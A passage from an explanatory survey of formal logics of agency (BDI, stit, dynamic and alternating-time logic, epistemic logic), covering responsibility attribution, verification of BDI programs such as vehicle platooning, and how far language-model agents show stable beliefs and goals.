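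| Extra goal world | Yes | No |

The filling is one of her goals because she has it in both goal worlds, but the pain is not, because it is missing from one of them. Intentions work the same way. The extra world is essential because pruning a tree in which every filling hurts cannot produce a painless filling.

The extra world, in which the filling is painless, is one that she does not believe possible. This fits poorly with Rao and Georgeff's description of goals and intentions as increasingly selective choices from what the agent believes possible.

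One reasonable defence is that goal worlds represent what would satisfy her, not what she expects. If the filling turned out to be painless, she would still have everything she intended. The extra world does not make her goals unrealistic either, because a painless filling happens in only one of her two goal worlds and so is not one of her goals. Her goals are neutral about the pain, which seems right for goals, although she surely has a desire to avoid it.

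A more serious problem is that the logic allows the extra world but doesn't require it. Without that world, the model still satisfies all the axioms, and she intends the pain. The logic shows that intending the filling without the pain is consistent, but it doesn't explain why we should describe her that way.

The same device also removes goals that the agent should keep. Suppose she believes that she can have the filling only if she goes to the dentist. If we add a goal world in which her tooth gets filled at home, she has the goal of a filling but not the goal of going to the dentist. But someone who plans as Bratman describes would adopt the goal of going to the dentist because it is a necessary means to the filling. In the logic, "if I have the filling, it will hurt" and "if I have the filling, I will have gone to the dentist" have the same form. Going to the dentist helps to bring the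 filling about and the pain doesn't, but neither formula represents this difference.

Other repairs have their own drawbacks. Sadek proposed changing Cohen and Levesque's system so that the preferred worlds only have to overlap with the believed ones. This allows a preferred world without pain, much as Rao and Georgeff's solution does. Meyer and colleagues describe another system that avoids treating side effects as intended by representing preferences without a single set of preferred worlds. In that system, however, an agent can prefer to have both a filling and a clean without preferring to have a filling.

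In *A Representationalist Theory of Intention*, Konolige and Pollack (1993) replaced the standard kind of modal logic for intention with a direct representation of the agent's cognitive state, which they argue is much simpler. A good reason to consider this is that whenever "intends" means "true in every world of a certain set", an agent intends everything that follows logically from what it intends. A patient who intends to have a filled tooth then also intends to have a tooth. Rao and Georgeff's extra worlds do not help, because she has a tooth in every world where she has a filled tooth.

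### Is intention anything over and above belief and preference?

Bratman held that intentions are distinct from beliefs and desires. In formalising his theory, Cohen and Levesque defined intention in terms of belief and preference, which Meyer and colleagues find surprising. Creel defends the approach because every additional basic operator makes a logic more complicated and harder to implement.

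Cohen and Levesque's reduction differs somewhat from the kind that Bratman opposed, because it identifies an intention with a pattern over time rather than with a belief and a preference held at one moment. In this pattern, an agent keeps a preference until it forms certain beliefs. This captures the stability that Bratman emphasised, but makes it hard to describe an agent that gives up an intention for a bad reason. If a fault wipes the robot's memory on the way to room 12, then by the simplified definition it never intended to deliver the parcel, because the goal didn't persist. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, the robot had the intention and lost it, which is what most people would say.

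This is a good reason to prefer a separate operator for intention, but it doesn't show that Bratman was right about the mind. Logicians can introduce a separate symbol for anything, and a robot that satisfies Rao and Georgeff's axioms might have only beliefs and preferences that change slowly.

Bratman's argument relied largely on the role intentions play in later planning, as a general plan becomes steadily more detailed. Meyer and colleagues point out that Cohen and Levesque's logic does not represent this refinement. Rao and Georgeff also left out how agents form intentions and modify them as circumstances change. In *BDI logics for BDI architectures* (2017), Herzig, Lorini and colleagues still called for research on intention to make better use of work on automated planning and on how agents revise their beliefs. As long as the logics leave out most of what Bratman thought intentions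 were for, they cannot show whether beliefs and preferences could serve the same purposes.

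## How does formal logic represent action, choice and ability?

In the logics of intention, the modeller labels each event with the agent who performs it, but nothing explains what makes the event that agent's doing. Logicians who study action itself have two main ways of representing it. In *dynamic logic*, which computer scientists invented to reason about programs, each action has a name and formulas describe what is true after it. In the logic of *seeing to it that*, or *stit*, which comes from the philosophers Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and John Horty, a formula mentions only an agent and a result. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard (2018), in *Action theories*, illustrate the difference with someone who brings it about that a computer is on. A stit formula can express only that the person brought this about, while dynamic logic can also express that they did it by pushing the power button.

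### Actions as steps between states

In dynamic logic, possible worlds are states, and actions lead from one state to another. If a robot pushes a door, it may end up in a state where the door is open or, if the door sticks, in one where it is still shut. For an action α:

- [α]φ is true in a state if φ is true in every state that α could lead to from there.
- ⟨α⟩φ is true in a state if φ is true in at least one of them.

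So ⟨push⟩open is true and [push]open is false.

Logicians can build complex actions out of simple ones. Herzig and colleagues describe felling a tree as chopping for as long as the tree is standing and stopping once it is down. A language-model agent fixing a bug can follow the same pattern, editing the code while the tests fail and stopping once they pass. If *r* is this procedure, [*r*]pass is true only because no run of *r* is complete until the tests pass, so it would be true even of an agent that could never fix the bug. ⟨*r*⟩pass is more informative, since it requires at least one possible run that ends in success. Neither formula implies that the agent will carry out *r*.

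Anyone who uses dynamic logic also has to specify what each action leaves unchanged, which is usually much harder than listing its effects. AI researchers call this the *frame problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009) explains Raymond Reiter's partial solution with the example of a vase. After any action, the vase is broken if and only if the action was dropping it and it is fragile, or it was already broken and the action was not repairing it. This single rule covers every action, but it works only if the modeller knows all the relevant actions and all the properties that can change. Nobody knows all of these in the open environments that Foster considers typical of language-model agents.

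### Choices that rule out futures

In stit logic, a *history* is one complete course of events. An agent usually cannot pick a single history, but its choice can rule some out. Suppose a robot has to get a parcel to room 12 by noon. It can carry the parcel itself, which leaves histories 1 and 2 open, or hand it to a porter, which leaves histories 3 and 4 open:

| History | What the robot chooses | What happens next | Does the parcel arrive by noon? | Does the robot see to it? |
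|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries the parcel | It takes the lift | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Carries the parcel | The lift is busy, so it takes the ramp | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Hands it to the porter | The porter forgets | No | No |
| 4 | Hands it to the porter | The porter remembers | Yes | No |

In history 4 the parcel arrives, but the robot's choice did not guarantee this, because history 3, in which the parcel does not arrive, was still possible.

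There are two common versions of the definition. Both concern a particular moment and a particular history *h* that passes through it:

- *Chellas stit*, named after Brian Chellas: the agent sees to it that φ if φ is true in every history that its choice in *h* leaves open.
- *Deliberative stit*: the same condition holds, and φ is also false in at least one history that was possible at that moment.

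The extra requirement matters when the result is already settled. Suppose the recipient will collect the parcel herself if it is late, so that she has it by one o'clock in all four histories. By the Chellas definition, the robot sees to it that she has the parcel by one, whatever it chooses, and also sees to it that 2 + 2 = 4. The deliberative definition avoids both results, but it also implies that a robot that carries the parcel upstairs does not see to it that she has it by one. Defenders can reply that the robot does see to it that she gets the parcel without leaving her room, which is a more specific result.

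The deliberative definition also covers refraining, which is seeing to it that one does not see to something. When the robot hands over the parcel, it guarantees that it is not seeing to the delivery, and it could have chosen otherwise, so it refrains from seeing to the delivery, even in history 4, where the parcel arrives. If the robot refrains from refraining, it must be in history 1 or 2, where it sees to the delivery. Herzig and colleagues report that this holds in general, so refraining from refraining from something is the same as doing it. But by this definition, a robot that had never considered carrying the parcel would also be refraining, which is not how people use the word.

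Stit logic becomes more restrictive when several agents choose at once, because it requires every combination of their choices to be possible. Herzig and colleagues consider two agents at a door too narrow for both. Each can enter if the other waits, but they cannot both enter at once, so the logic can treat trying to enter as a choice, but not entering itself.

This assumption implies that an agent can never get another agent to see to something that was still open. Suppose the robot's choice guarantees that the porter sees to it, by a choice made at the same moment, that the parcel arrives. Every choice open to the porter is compatible with the robot's, so every one of them must guarantee that the parcel arrives, which means the delivery was already settled. This result is awkward for software agents, since they mostly act because somebody has given them a task. An older family of logics,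 about "bringing it about that", does not make this assumption and allows one agent to make another act.

### What a group can force

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) sets out a logic for computer systems whose behaviour depends partly on their surroundings. The logic can express what a group of agents could achieve over a longer period by working together. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the group A has a joint strategy that makes φ true whatever everyone else does. A strategy is a plan that gives an action for each situation that might arise.

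If a receptionist has the only key to room 12, ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩(the parcel gets in) is false, because the receptionist can refuse to open the door. But ⟨⟨robot, receptionist⟩⟩(the parcel gets in) is true. Alur and colleagues give the example of several processors that share a memory. Engineers could use an earlier logic to state that a processor will always be able to read and write if all the others cooperate. With Alur and colleagues' logic, they can state that it will always be able to do so even if the others don't, which is closer to what engineers want.

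Both this logic and stit logic treat ability as having a way to guarantee the result, which is stricter than the everyday idea. Herzig and colleagues cite Anthony Kenny's example of an expert dart player, who can hit the bullseye in the everyday sense because she usually succeeds when she tries. By the strict standard she lacks the ability, because she cannot guarantee a hit. So does a language-model agent that fixes a certain kind of bug 95 times out of 100. Probabilities are a natural way to relax the standard, and *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a probabilistic version of the logic to define causal responsibility.

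### The safe with an unknown code

A more serious problem is that Alur and colleagues' basic logic assumes that agents always know the state of the world. Jamroga and Ågotnes illustrate the problem in *Constructive Knowledge* with a story about a banker and a robber. The banker sets the code of a safe and leaves. The right code opens the safe, but if the robber types a wrong one, the vault door shuts and traps him inside.

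In the basic logic, the robber can open the safe. His strategy is to type 00000 if the code is 00000, 00001 if it is 00001, and so on. He cannot follow this strategy, because the safe looks the same to him whatever the code is. An agent can follow a strategy only if it gives the same action in situations that the agent cannot tell apart.

Requiring this still isn't enough. Suppose the banker has set the code to 23087 and gone to lunch. "Type 23087" is a plan that the robber could carry out, and it would work. He even knows that some plan of this kind would work, but he doesn't know which one. Jamroga and Ågotnes therefore distinguish four levels of ability, from weakest to strongest:

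1. The agent might happen to behave in a way that brings about the result.
2. The agent has an executable strategy that would bring it about.
3. The agent knows that it has such a strategy.
4. The agent knows which strategy it is.

The robber reaches the third level but not the fourth. For each code he considers possible, he could type something that would open the safe, but no single entry would work for all of them. Oddly, at the second and third levels, the robber has no executable strategy that is sure to work before the banker chooses a code, but he acquires one as soon as the code is set, without learning anything. Only the fourth level seems close to what people mean when they say that someone can open a safe.

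A language-model agent with a bug to fix often starts at the third level. If the program worked yesterday, some edit will repair it, and the agent is able to write that edit but doesn't yet know what it is. Unlike the robber, though, the agent can usually try again after a mistake, so it may know a strategy that is sure to work, such as undoing the changes made since then one at a time until the tests pass.

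The knowledge a group needs to act together depends on whether its members can talk beforehand. A gang of robbers who can talk need only pool what they know. If they can't, each must recognise the same plan and know that the others recognise it too.

### Joining ability to belief and intention

Meyer helped to develop a framework called KARO (for knowledge, ability, result and opportunity), which adds knowledge, belief, desire and ability to dynamic logic. It separates being able to do something from having the opportunity. A lion in a zoo, in an example that Herzig and colleagues take from Dag Elgesem, is able to catch a zebra, although it may never get the chance. Meyer and colleagues define the main notions roughly as follows:

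- An agent has the *practical possibility* of achieving φ by doing α if it is able to do α, has the opportunity, and α can lead to φ.
- It *can* achieve φ by doing α if it knows that it has this practical possibility.
- φ is a *goal* if the agent desires it, it is not yet true, and the agent has the practical possibility of achieving it by some sequence of actions.
- The agent *possibly intends* to do α to achieve φ if it can achieve φ by doing α and knows that φ is one of its goals.

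Because the action has a name, these definitions handle the safe example easily. There is no code that the robber knows would open the safe, so by these definitions he cannot open it and does not even possibly intend to.

An agent commits to an action it possibly intends by adding the action to its agenda, and it cannot remove the action while it still possibly intends it. Whether the robot is committed to delivering a parcel this morning therefore depends on what is on its agenda this morning. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, it also depends on whether the robot would keep the goal.

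Stit ("seeing to it that") logic is better suited to describing how an agent brings something about. Jan Broersen defines *knowingly* doing something as knowing that one is seeing to it. A robber who correctly guesses a safe's code sees to it that the safe opens, because his choice guarantees it, but he does not do so knowingly. Broersen also assumes that agents cannot know what others are choosing at the same moment.

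Caroline Semmling and Heinrich Wansing added belief, desire and intention to stit logic with as few assumptions as possible. Meyer and colleagues point out that the resulting logic allows a robot to intend to deliver a parcel, intend to use the lift if it delivers the parcel, and intend not to use the lift. Any two of these intentions are compatible, but all three are not. Requiring an agent's intentions to be jointly consistent would rule out this combination, but Meyer and colleagues say it is unclear which axioms would express that requirement.

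### Which agent is responsible?

Recent work uses these logics to assign responsibility when artificial agents cause harm. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), which deals with systems such as self-driving cars and medical assistants, counts an agent as responsible for a bad outcome if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the other agents did. If nobody is responsible for a bad outcome in this sense, there is a *responsibility gap*.

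Suppose two medical systems review a harmful prescription at the same time, and the pharmacy issues it if either approves. The table compares this definition with two others for this case. Emiliano Lorini and François Schwarzentruber hold that one of two agents could have prevented an outcome if the other agent's choice did not guarantee it. The other definition, in the last column, is deliberative stit.

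| System 1 | System 2 | Who could have guaranteed safety? | Who could have prevented the harm, given the other's choice? | Who saw to the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Refuses | Neither | System 1 | System 1 |
| Refuses | Approves | Neither | System 2 | System 2 |
| Approves | Approves | Neither | Neither | Both |

The first definition leaves a responsibility gap in all three cases. Even a system that approved the prescription alone is not responsible, because refusing would not have stopped the other system from approving. This seems wrong, and deliberative stit does better. But the first definition does better if the pharmacy needs both approvals. When both systems approve, deliberative stit implies that neither sees to the harm, because neither approval guarantees it, yet each system could have guaranteed safety by refusing. A good definition of responsibility probably has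 to consider both what an agent ensured and what it could have prevented.

Inability can also excuse an agent. *Beyond Ability* (2026) suggests that a group that is fully unable to determine an outcome cannot be responsible for it. This would not excuse a system whose approval was enough to issue the prescription. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) holds that an agent who does not know how to fulfil an obligation should also, in principle, be excused. For example, it would be unfair to blame someone for failing to free a person from a vault when they did not know the code.

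Similar tools can represent legal duties. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) analyses the European Union's law on AI using a stit operator and obligations that belong to particular agents. It encodes both for a proof assistant, a program that checks formal arguments.

### Where the choices come from

All these verdicts depend on information the modeller supplies. A stit model starts with a set of agents and the choices each has at each moment. Alur and colleagues start with a number of players and the moves open to each, and in KARO a function lists what the agent is able to do. Kenton and colleagues use the results of experiments to look for decisions, but these logics can analyse agency only after someone has specified which things are agents.

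The players need not be agents in any ordinary sense. Alur and colleagues allow a player to represent the environment, and Jamroga and Ågotnes use an "environment" player to deal cards to two gambling robots. A modeller could also treat the weather as a player that chooses between rain and sunshine. If it rained, the weather would count as having seen to it that the streets were wet.

The same applies to the two people who go off the cliff. If the modeller gives the diver a choice between jumping and staying, she sees to it that she ends up in the sea. If the modeller gives the person who slips only one option, that option rules nothing out, so by the deliberative definition he sees to nothing. Both results are right, but the modeller had to know who was diving and who was slipping before assigning their choices.

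It is less clear what the modeller should count as a choice for a language-model agent. The language model gives a probability to each possible continuation of the text, and the software around it often picks among them at random. If the modeller treats each possible edit as a choice, an agent that makes the right edit sees to it that the bug is fixed. If the modeller instead treats the random pick as something that happens to the agent, like the porter's forgetting, the agent has only one choice and the bug is fixed by luck. The truth conditions for stit are the same in both models and do not determine which one to use.

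## What can a logic of agency establish about a real system?

A logic of agency shows what follows from a model, but someone has to supply the model. How much this matters depends on what the logic is for. Engineers use logics of agency to specify what a system should do, to program it, to verify the program and to explain the system's choices, and each use connects the formulas to the machine differently.

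### Specifying: the order in which aircraft land

*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes OASIS, an air-traffic management system then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. The system ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once. Each arriving aircraft had its own agent, and other agents modelled the wind or worked out the landing order.

Rao and Georgeff model an aircraft's agent with possible worlds. If the wind is the only uncertainty, there is one belief world for each wind speed the aircraft might meet at the next point on its route. Each world branches wherever the aircraft could choose a different speed or altitude. Removing the branches in which the aircraft misses its assigned landing time leaves the desire worlds. Keeping only the best of the remaining branches, judged by fuel use and performance, leaves the intention worlds.

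The agent that orders the landings follows the single-minded strategy. It keeps to its chosen order until it believes all the aircraft have landed, or until it no longer believes the next one can arrive on time. If the wind shifts but every aircraft can still meet its slot, the agent does nothing. Under classical decision theory, it would recalculate the whole order after any such shift, and the wind might change again before it finished.

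A specification like this prescribes how a system should behave. If OASIS had reshuffled the queue at every gust, its engineers would have blamed the program rather than the logic. Rao and Georgeff accordingly deny that any one set of axioms is correct for all agents. They list twelve ways of relating belief, desire and intention worlds, and leave engineers to choose one that suits the application. Cohen and Levesque, however, also wanted their logic to approximate a theory of human action. Used that way, the axioms describe how people act, and anyone who doesn't conform to them is evidence against them.

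### Programming: the loop of a BDI program

Rao and Georgeff also give a program that runs on beliefs, desires and intentions. It repeats this cycle:

1. Read the queue of new events and list the options they open up.
2. Deliberate, which means selecting some of these options.
3. Add the selected options to the intentions.
4. If an intention calls for a basic action now, carry it out.
5. Add any new outside events to the queue.
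6. Drop desires and intentions that have succeeded.
7. Drop desires and intentions that have become impossible.

Suppose a delivery robot has received an order for room 12 and can take the lift or the ramp. It selects the lift and sets off, then receives a message that the lift has broken down. The robot drops the intention to use the lift but keeps the desire to deliver the parcel, and on the next cycle it can select the ramp.

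Rao and Georgeff call this loop an idealisation. It assumes that the program can work out everything that follows from its beliefs. No program can do this in general, and trying could take too long for a system that has to react to aircraft. Their practical version stores only simple facts about the present, such as "the lift is broken". It keeps its know-how in plans. Each plan has a triggering event, a condition that must hold before it can run, and a list of steps. An intention is a stack of plans in progress.

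### Verifying: a vehicle that waits for permission

In a vehicle platoon, a person drives the leading vehicle and the others follow automatically. A vehicle that wants to join must ask the leader, which first has the platoon open a gap if the newcomer is joining in the middle. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, programmed the decisions of each following vehicle in GWENDOLEN, a BDI language. The plan for changing lane is roughly as follows:

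- *Trigger*: the vehicle has the goal of joining the platoon.
- *Condition*: it believes that the leader has agreed, and does not believe that it has already changed lane.
- *Steps*: switch speed and steering to manual, start the lane change, and wait until it believes the change is complete.

A human driver does the steering, so the agent's own action is to start the manoeuvre.

One requirement is that a vehicle must not start to change lane before the leader has agreed. In slightly simplified notation, the matching property is

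¬*start* W Bel *agreed*

where W means "unless". Kamali and colleagues also write out a weaker version, which covers only the case in which the agreement never arrives. The difference matters, because a vehicle that pulled out too early and got permission afterwards would satisfy the weaker version.

They checked such properties with a *model checker*, a program that explores every possible run of a system. Theirs, called AJPF, runs the agent's actual code and feeds it every combination of messages and sensor reports it could receive. The check took about 12 hours and found no violation. AJPF is too slow for a whole platoon, so they hand-built a simpler model of a leader and three followers and checked it with another program in under three seconds. In that model, a vehicle receives an agreement only after the platoon has opened the gap, and joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds.

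Kamali and colleagues did not include the steering and speed controllers in the proof, leaving them to the standard methods of control engineering. They also left out the procedures for coping with delayed messages, because adding these gave AJPF so many states to explore that it could not verify anything.

The property concerns what the vehicle believes. If a radio fault stored an agreement that the leader never sent, the vehicle could start its manoeuvre with no gap to move into, and the property would still hold. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) acknowledge this limit in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*. They aim to show that an agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe, and they describe their guarantees as covering decisions rather than external effects.

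Their search-and-rescue robot shows what it takes to get from beliefs to facts. The robot looks for a trapped person on a grid of nine squares. Using AJPF, Dennis and colleagues verified that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe that it has visited every square. They could then prove that it will actually find the person, but only with three further assumptions:

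- The robot believes it sees a person exactly when they are in the same square.
- It believes it is in a square exactly when it is.
- The person stays still.

If the person crawls from one square to another, the proof fails. The agent's code cannot make the proof's assumptions true, so engineers have to test them on the sensors and motors. The advantage of the method is that it states the assumptions as separate formulas that a reader can see, instead of leaving them implicit in a simulation of the world.

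### Explaining: why the vehicle stayed in its lane

The same program makes it easy to explain a choice. If someone asks why a vehicle stayed in its lane when there was plenty of room, the answer is that it had the goal of joining but lacked the belief that the leader had agreed, which the plan for changing lane requires. Dennis and colleagues think such explanations would be useful after an accident or a near miss, when investigators want to know what information a system had and what it was trying to achieve. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) also suggests translating the verified formulas into ordinary language, so that people without training in logic can check that the formulas match the system's requirements.

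These explanations have better support than most talk of what machines believe. More than one set of beliefs fits the behaviour of McCarthy's thermostat, and nothing inside it gives a reason to prefer one. In the vehicle, the plan did not run because the entry was missing, and adding the entry would have let it run. Davidson thought this kind of causal link distinguished the reason someone acts on from other reasons they have. The entry may still not be a belief in every sense in which a driver has beliefs.

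### Where are the possible worlds?

The specification of OASIS has a possible world for every wind speed, but the running program instead contains a list of current facts, a library of plans and some stacks of plans in progress. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* (de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, 2002) calls the gap between agent logics and agent programming "a long and lasting problem".

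A model checker can work directly on possible worlds if someone supplies them. La Torre and Parlato (2020), in *On the Model-Checking of Branching-time Temporal Logic with BDI Modalities*, give the example of a robot that fetches beer and answers the door. The modeller draws four worlds, one for each combination of whether there is beer in the refrigerator and whether someone is at the door. When the bell rings, the robot can rule out the two worlds in which nobody is at the door. In this model, whenever the robot believes there is beer, it can possibly bring one back. This result is about the modeller's diagram, and it applies to a robot in a kitchen only if something in that robot changes as the diagram requires. To check that, we need to know what to look for in the robot.

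*What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) defines knowledge using all the situations that could arise, each of which combines a state of the environment with a state of every component. A component knows φ if φ is true in every possible situation in which that component is in the same state as it is now. Those situations are its possible worlds. If a thermostat's metal strip is bent only when the room is below 19 degrees, a thermostat with a bent strip knows that the room is below 19 degrees. The definition applies equally to people, robots and simple sensors.

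What the thermostat knows therefore depends on which situations the engineer counts as possible. If the engineer includes one in which rust has bent the strip in a warm room, the thermostat no longer knows that the room is cold, even though the thermostat itself hasn't changed. Fagin and colleagues call this notion of knowledge external. Designers use it to reason about the system, and the component itself may not be able to answer questions using what it knows.

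Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, used a similar definition to build machines that know things without storing any sentences. One of Kaelbling's later examples, quoted in the survey page *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, starts with three statements from a programmer:

- Whenever bit 1 is on, it is raining.
- Whenever it is raining, the ground is wet.
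- Once wet, the ground does not dry before the sun appears.

The programmer asks for an output bit that is on only if the ground is wet, and a compiler produces the circuit. One bit of memory would be enough if the circuit also had an input for sunshine. Rain would turn the bit on, and sunshine without rain would turn it off.

This circuit satisfies all the axioms of S5, the standard logic of knowledge, which combines both kinds of introspection with the rule that whatever is known is true. Negative introspection holds trivially here and requires no self-awareness. When the output is off, the circuit doesn't know that the ground is wet. The same is true in every situation where the circuit is in that state, so by definition it knows that it doesn't know.

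S5 sometimes allows a state of knowledge that the machines it describes could never reach. In an example from Fagin and colleagues, a robot, Alice, doesn't know whether it is raining. She does know that if it is raining, another robot, Bob, knows it, and that if it is dry, Bob doesn't know that it is dry. If it were dry, Bob could honestly tell Alice that he didn't know it was raining, and she could work out that it was dry. But two robots with no information about the weather cannot discover it by talking to each other, so it must be raining. The same reasoning applies whenever Alice has this information, so she knows it is raining, which contradicts the assumption that she doesn't.

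Now let *p* be "the line between us is working", and suppose Alice has just sent Bob a greeting. If the greeting arrived, Bob knows that the line works, but Alice doesn't know whether it arrived. The description now fits. The argument about rain assumes that the weather does not affect the messages and that robots never forget. S5 contains neither assumption, so anyone who uses it to analyse a real system also has to know about the system's memory and wiring.

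The other answer is to look for stored data. *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) describes this as the prevailing view of the time. On this view, a machine knows a fact if its state contains a sentence that expresses the fact, or if its sentences logically imply it. In AJPF's practical version, an agent counts as believing a statement if the programming language can derive it from the agent's stored beliefs, and as intending something if it is one of the agent's goals and the agent has selected a plan for it.

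| | Knowledge as a relation between states | Belief as stored data in a BDI program |
|---|---|---|
| When does the system know or believe that the ground is wet? | When the ground is wet in every possible situation in which the system is in its present state | When it stores "the ground is wet" or can derive it by its rules |
| Can it be wrong? | No | Yes |
| Does it include every logical consequence? | Yes | Only those that the rules can derive |
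| Can the system use it in choosing what to do? | Not necessarily | Yes, if a plan checks for it |
| Does the rain circuit have it? | Yes | No |

Stored data seems the better choice for verifying a designed program, because the program's plans use that data. The state-based account is more useful for a machine with no such store, as long as nobody assumes that the machine can use the information its state carries.

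### Believing everything that follows

By the standard definition of belief, an agent believes every consequence of its beliefs. Logicians call this *logical omniscience*. For example, 8,633 is not prime, because it is 89 × 97. This is true in every possible world, so by this definition every agent believes it, including the rain circuit and people who have never thought about it.

Assuming that an agent knows all the logical consequences of what it knows does little harm if "knows" is only a designer's term for the information that a state carries, but it seriously undermines predictions of what a system will do. For example, it implies that a robber could break any code that is breakable in principle, however long the calculation would take.

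Rao and Georgeff's practical program avoids the problem by storing only simple facts and their negations. It has no general rule for drawing conclusions, so its only beliefs are those that somebody or something has put in the store. However, the program cannot represent much of what the logic can. The delivery robot can store "the recipient is in room 12", but not "the recipient is in room 12 or room 14". It also can't store "if the lift is broken, the ramp will be crowded" as a belief, so a programmer has to build this into a plan instead.

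GWENDOLEN restores some of what is missing by letting programmers write rules for deriving beliefs. The rescue robot, for example, looks for squares that it doesn't believe are empty, and if it finds none, it concludes that the area is empty. But it can draw only the conclusions that someone has written a rule for. The programmer also has to accept that if a belief isn't found in the store, the robot counts as not having it.

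As a result, these programs do not satisfy the logic that inspired them. In the logic, an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, but a program's beliefs include only a few of those consequences. A theorem about ideal agents doesn't automatically apply to a BDI program, so Kamali and colleagues had to check the code itself.

### Passing and failing the axioms

The rain circuit satisfies the axioms of knowledge, but few people would call it an agent. A logic that also includes goals and intentions still does not exclude such simple things. Suppose we model a stone rolling down a hill, with the actual world as its only belief world, goal world and intention world. The stone's beliefs are consistent because there is a world in which they are all true. Both kinds of introspection hold because the set of belief worlds never varies. Rao and Georgeff's sub-world rules also hold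 because each world is a sub-world of itself. In this model, the stone believes everything that is true and intends everything that is bound to happen, including reaching the bottom of the hill.

The model of the stone is useless, as Wooldridge and Jennings would say of a light switch with beliefs. But that judgement depends on comparing the model with simpler descriptions of the stone, and the comparison is not part of the axioms. An engineer could add axioms to exclude this stone, but it would be much harder to exclude every device that someone could describe in the required way, because the axioms restrict how the sets of worlds relate to one another, while the modeller decides what the sets represent.

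People routinely violate the axioms. The programmer may believe that every test in a certain folder runs overnight and that her new test is in that folder, yet not realise that the new test will run tonight. She may hold two contradictory beliefs about the code and discover this only when the program crashes. She is still acting when she edits the file, and if agency required logical omniscience and perfect consistency, no human would be an agent.

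So the axioms cannot show either that a system is an agent or that it is not. A proof can establish only that if a system's beliefs, goals and intentions are related as the model describes, the system will behave in certain ways. The platoon result is strong because Kamali and colleagues could show that this condition held for the vehicle's decisions. Engineers had built the belief store and the plans that consult it, and the researchers checked both with AJPF. The same theorem would be equally valid for a system that nobody built this way, but someone would have to find the states it refers to before applying it.

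### Language models inside BDI programs

Language models test this, because nobody designed a belief store into the trained network. *astra-langchain4j* (2026), which lets programs in the agent language ASTRA call language models, cites a recent survey as showing little work on combining the two. Existing combinations differ in how much of the decision they leave to the model.

In ASTRA, an ordinary BDI program decides when to call the model. ChatBDI uses a language model as an interface between people and BDI agents. NatBDI, which *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes, gives the model a larger role. It keeps the BDI cycle, but its plans are in ordinary language, and a model is trained to check whether the agent's current beliefs imply a plan's condition for use. *astra-langchain4j* also cites work in which a language model carries out the BDI cycle itself. *The Belief-Desire-Intention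 Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) instead puts a formal scheme of beliefs, desires and intentions into the model's prompt, to make its reasoning more consistent and easier to interpret.

The clearest measured results come from training for child helplines, where volunteers practise on a simulated child. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) keeps the child's beliefs and desires in a rule-based BDI system and adds language models to interpret what trainees write and to word the replies. In its tests, the language model's dialogue was no worse than dialogue written by people. The added components made the child more believable and improved trainees' attitudes, though the evidence that they made the training more engaging was weaker. The paper recommends using a language model alongside a BDI system rather than replacing either with the other, partly because the model's biases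 could distort the simulation. These results concern how people experienced the conversations, so they do not show that the combined system kept to its rules more reliably than a language model alone would.

Handing decisions to a trained network also removes some of what made verification possible. In GWENDOLEN, the store either supports the condition "the leader has agreed" or does not, and a model checker can try both cases. In NatBDI, a network has to classify "the leader says that should be fine" as an agreement or not. It may be right almost every time, but proving that the vehicle moves only after the network classifies a message as an agreement would not show that the classification was correct. If the network also chooses the action, there may be no separate condition to check. Its output can include "I believe the leader has agreed", but that sentence need not cause the next action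 the way an entry in the store causes a plan to run.

Engineers can recover part of the guarantee by keeping a record outside the network. Suppose the program around a coding agent records the result of each test run and refuses to release new software unless the latest result is a pass. Because this rule is in ordinary code, a model checker could verify that no request from the language model can bypass it. The proof would hold however the model arrived at its requests, but it would not show whether the model believes that the tests have passed.

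## Do language-model agents have stable beliefs and goals?

Suppose a coding agent reports that the tests pass. If it believes this, the belief should show in more than the report. The agent should give the same answer when someone rewords the question, and it should release the software instead of looking for the bug. Something inside the model should also vary with whether the tests passed, and should affect both the answer and the next step. Similarly, if the agent wants the tests to pass, it should rank outcomes consistently, work harder for the ones it ranks higher, and try something else when its first repair fails.

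People fail such tests too, since they contradict themselves and put off things they want to do. So a single failure doesn't show that a system has no beliefs or goals. But if a system failed repeatedly, ascribing beliefs and goals to it wouldn't help predict what it does.

### Does the answer survive a change of wording?

In the trolley problem, someone can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeats an earlier study that used such dilemmas to compare OpenAI's models. The original prompt always offered the answers in the order "Yes or No", asked for advice ("Should I pull the lever?") and named the scenario without describing it. When the replication removed these features, all four models converged on pulling the lever. GPT-4o did so 99 to 100% of the time, like the models trained to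 reason at length.

The apparent moral difference between the models therefore came from the wording of the prompt. But the replication also found a very stable underlying answer, at least for this dilemma. A person might likewise think it right to pull the lever but hesitate to advise a friend to do it. The paper also cites earlier results that are harder to excuse, in which formatting changes moved models' outputs by up to 76 percentage points.

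*Wavering Oracles* (2026) tests how three small open models revise their answers. When the question stayed the same, each model repeated its answer more than 99% of the time. The models then received feedback, such as an expression of doubt or a suggested answer, in three wordings. All three wordings of doubt had the same effect on Qwen3-4B for 92.1% of questions, while all three wordings that suggested the correct answer had the same effect on Gemma3-4B for only 7.8%.

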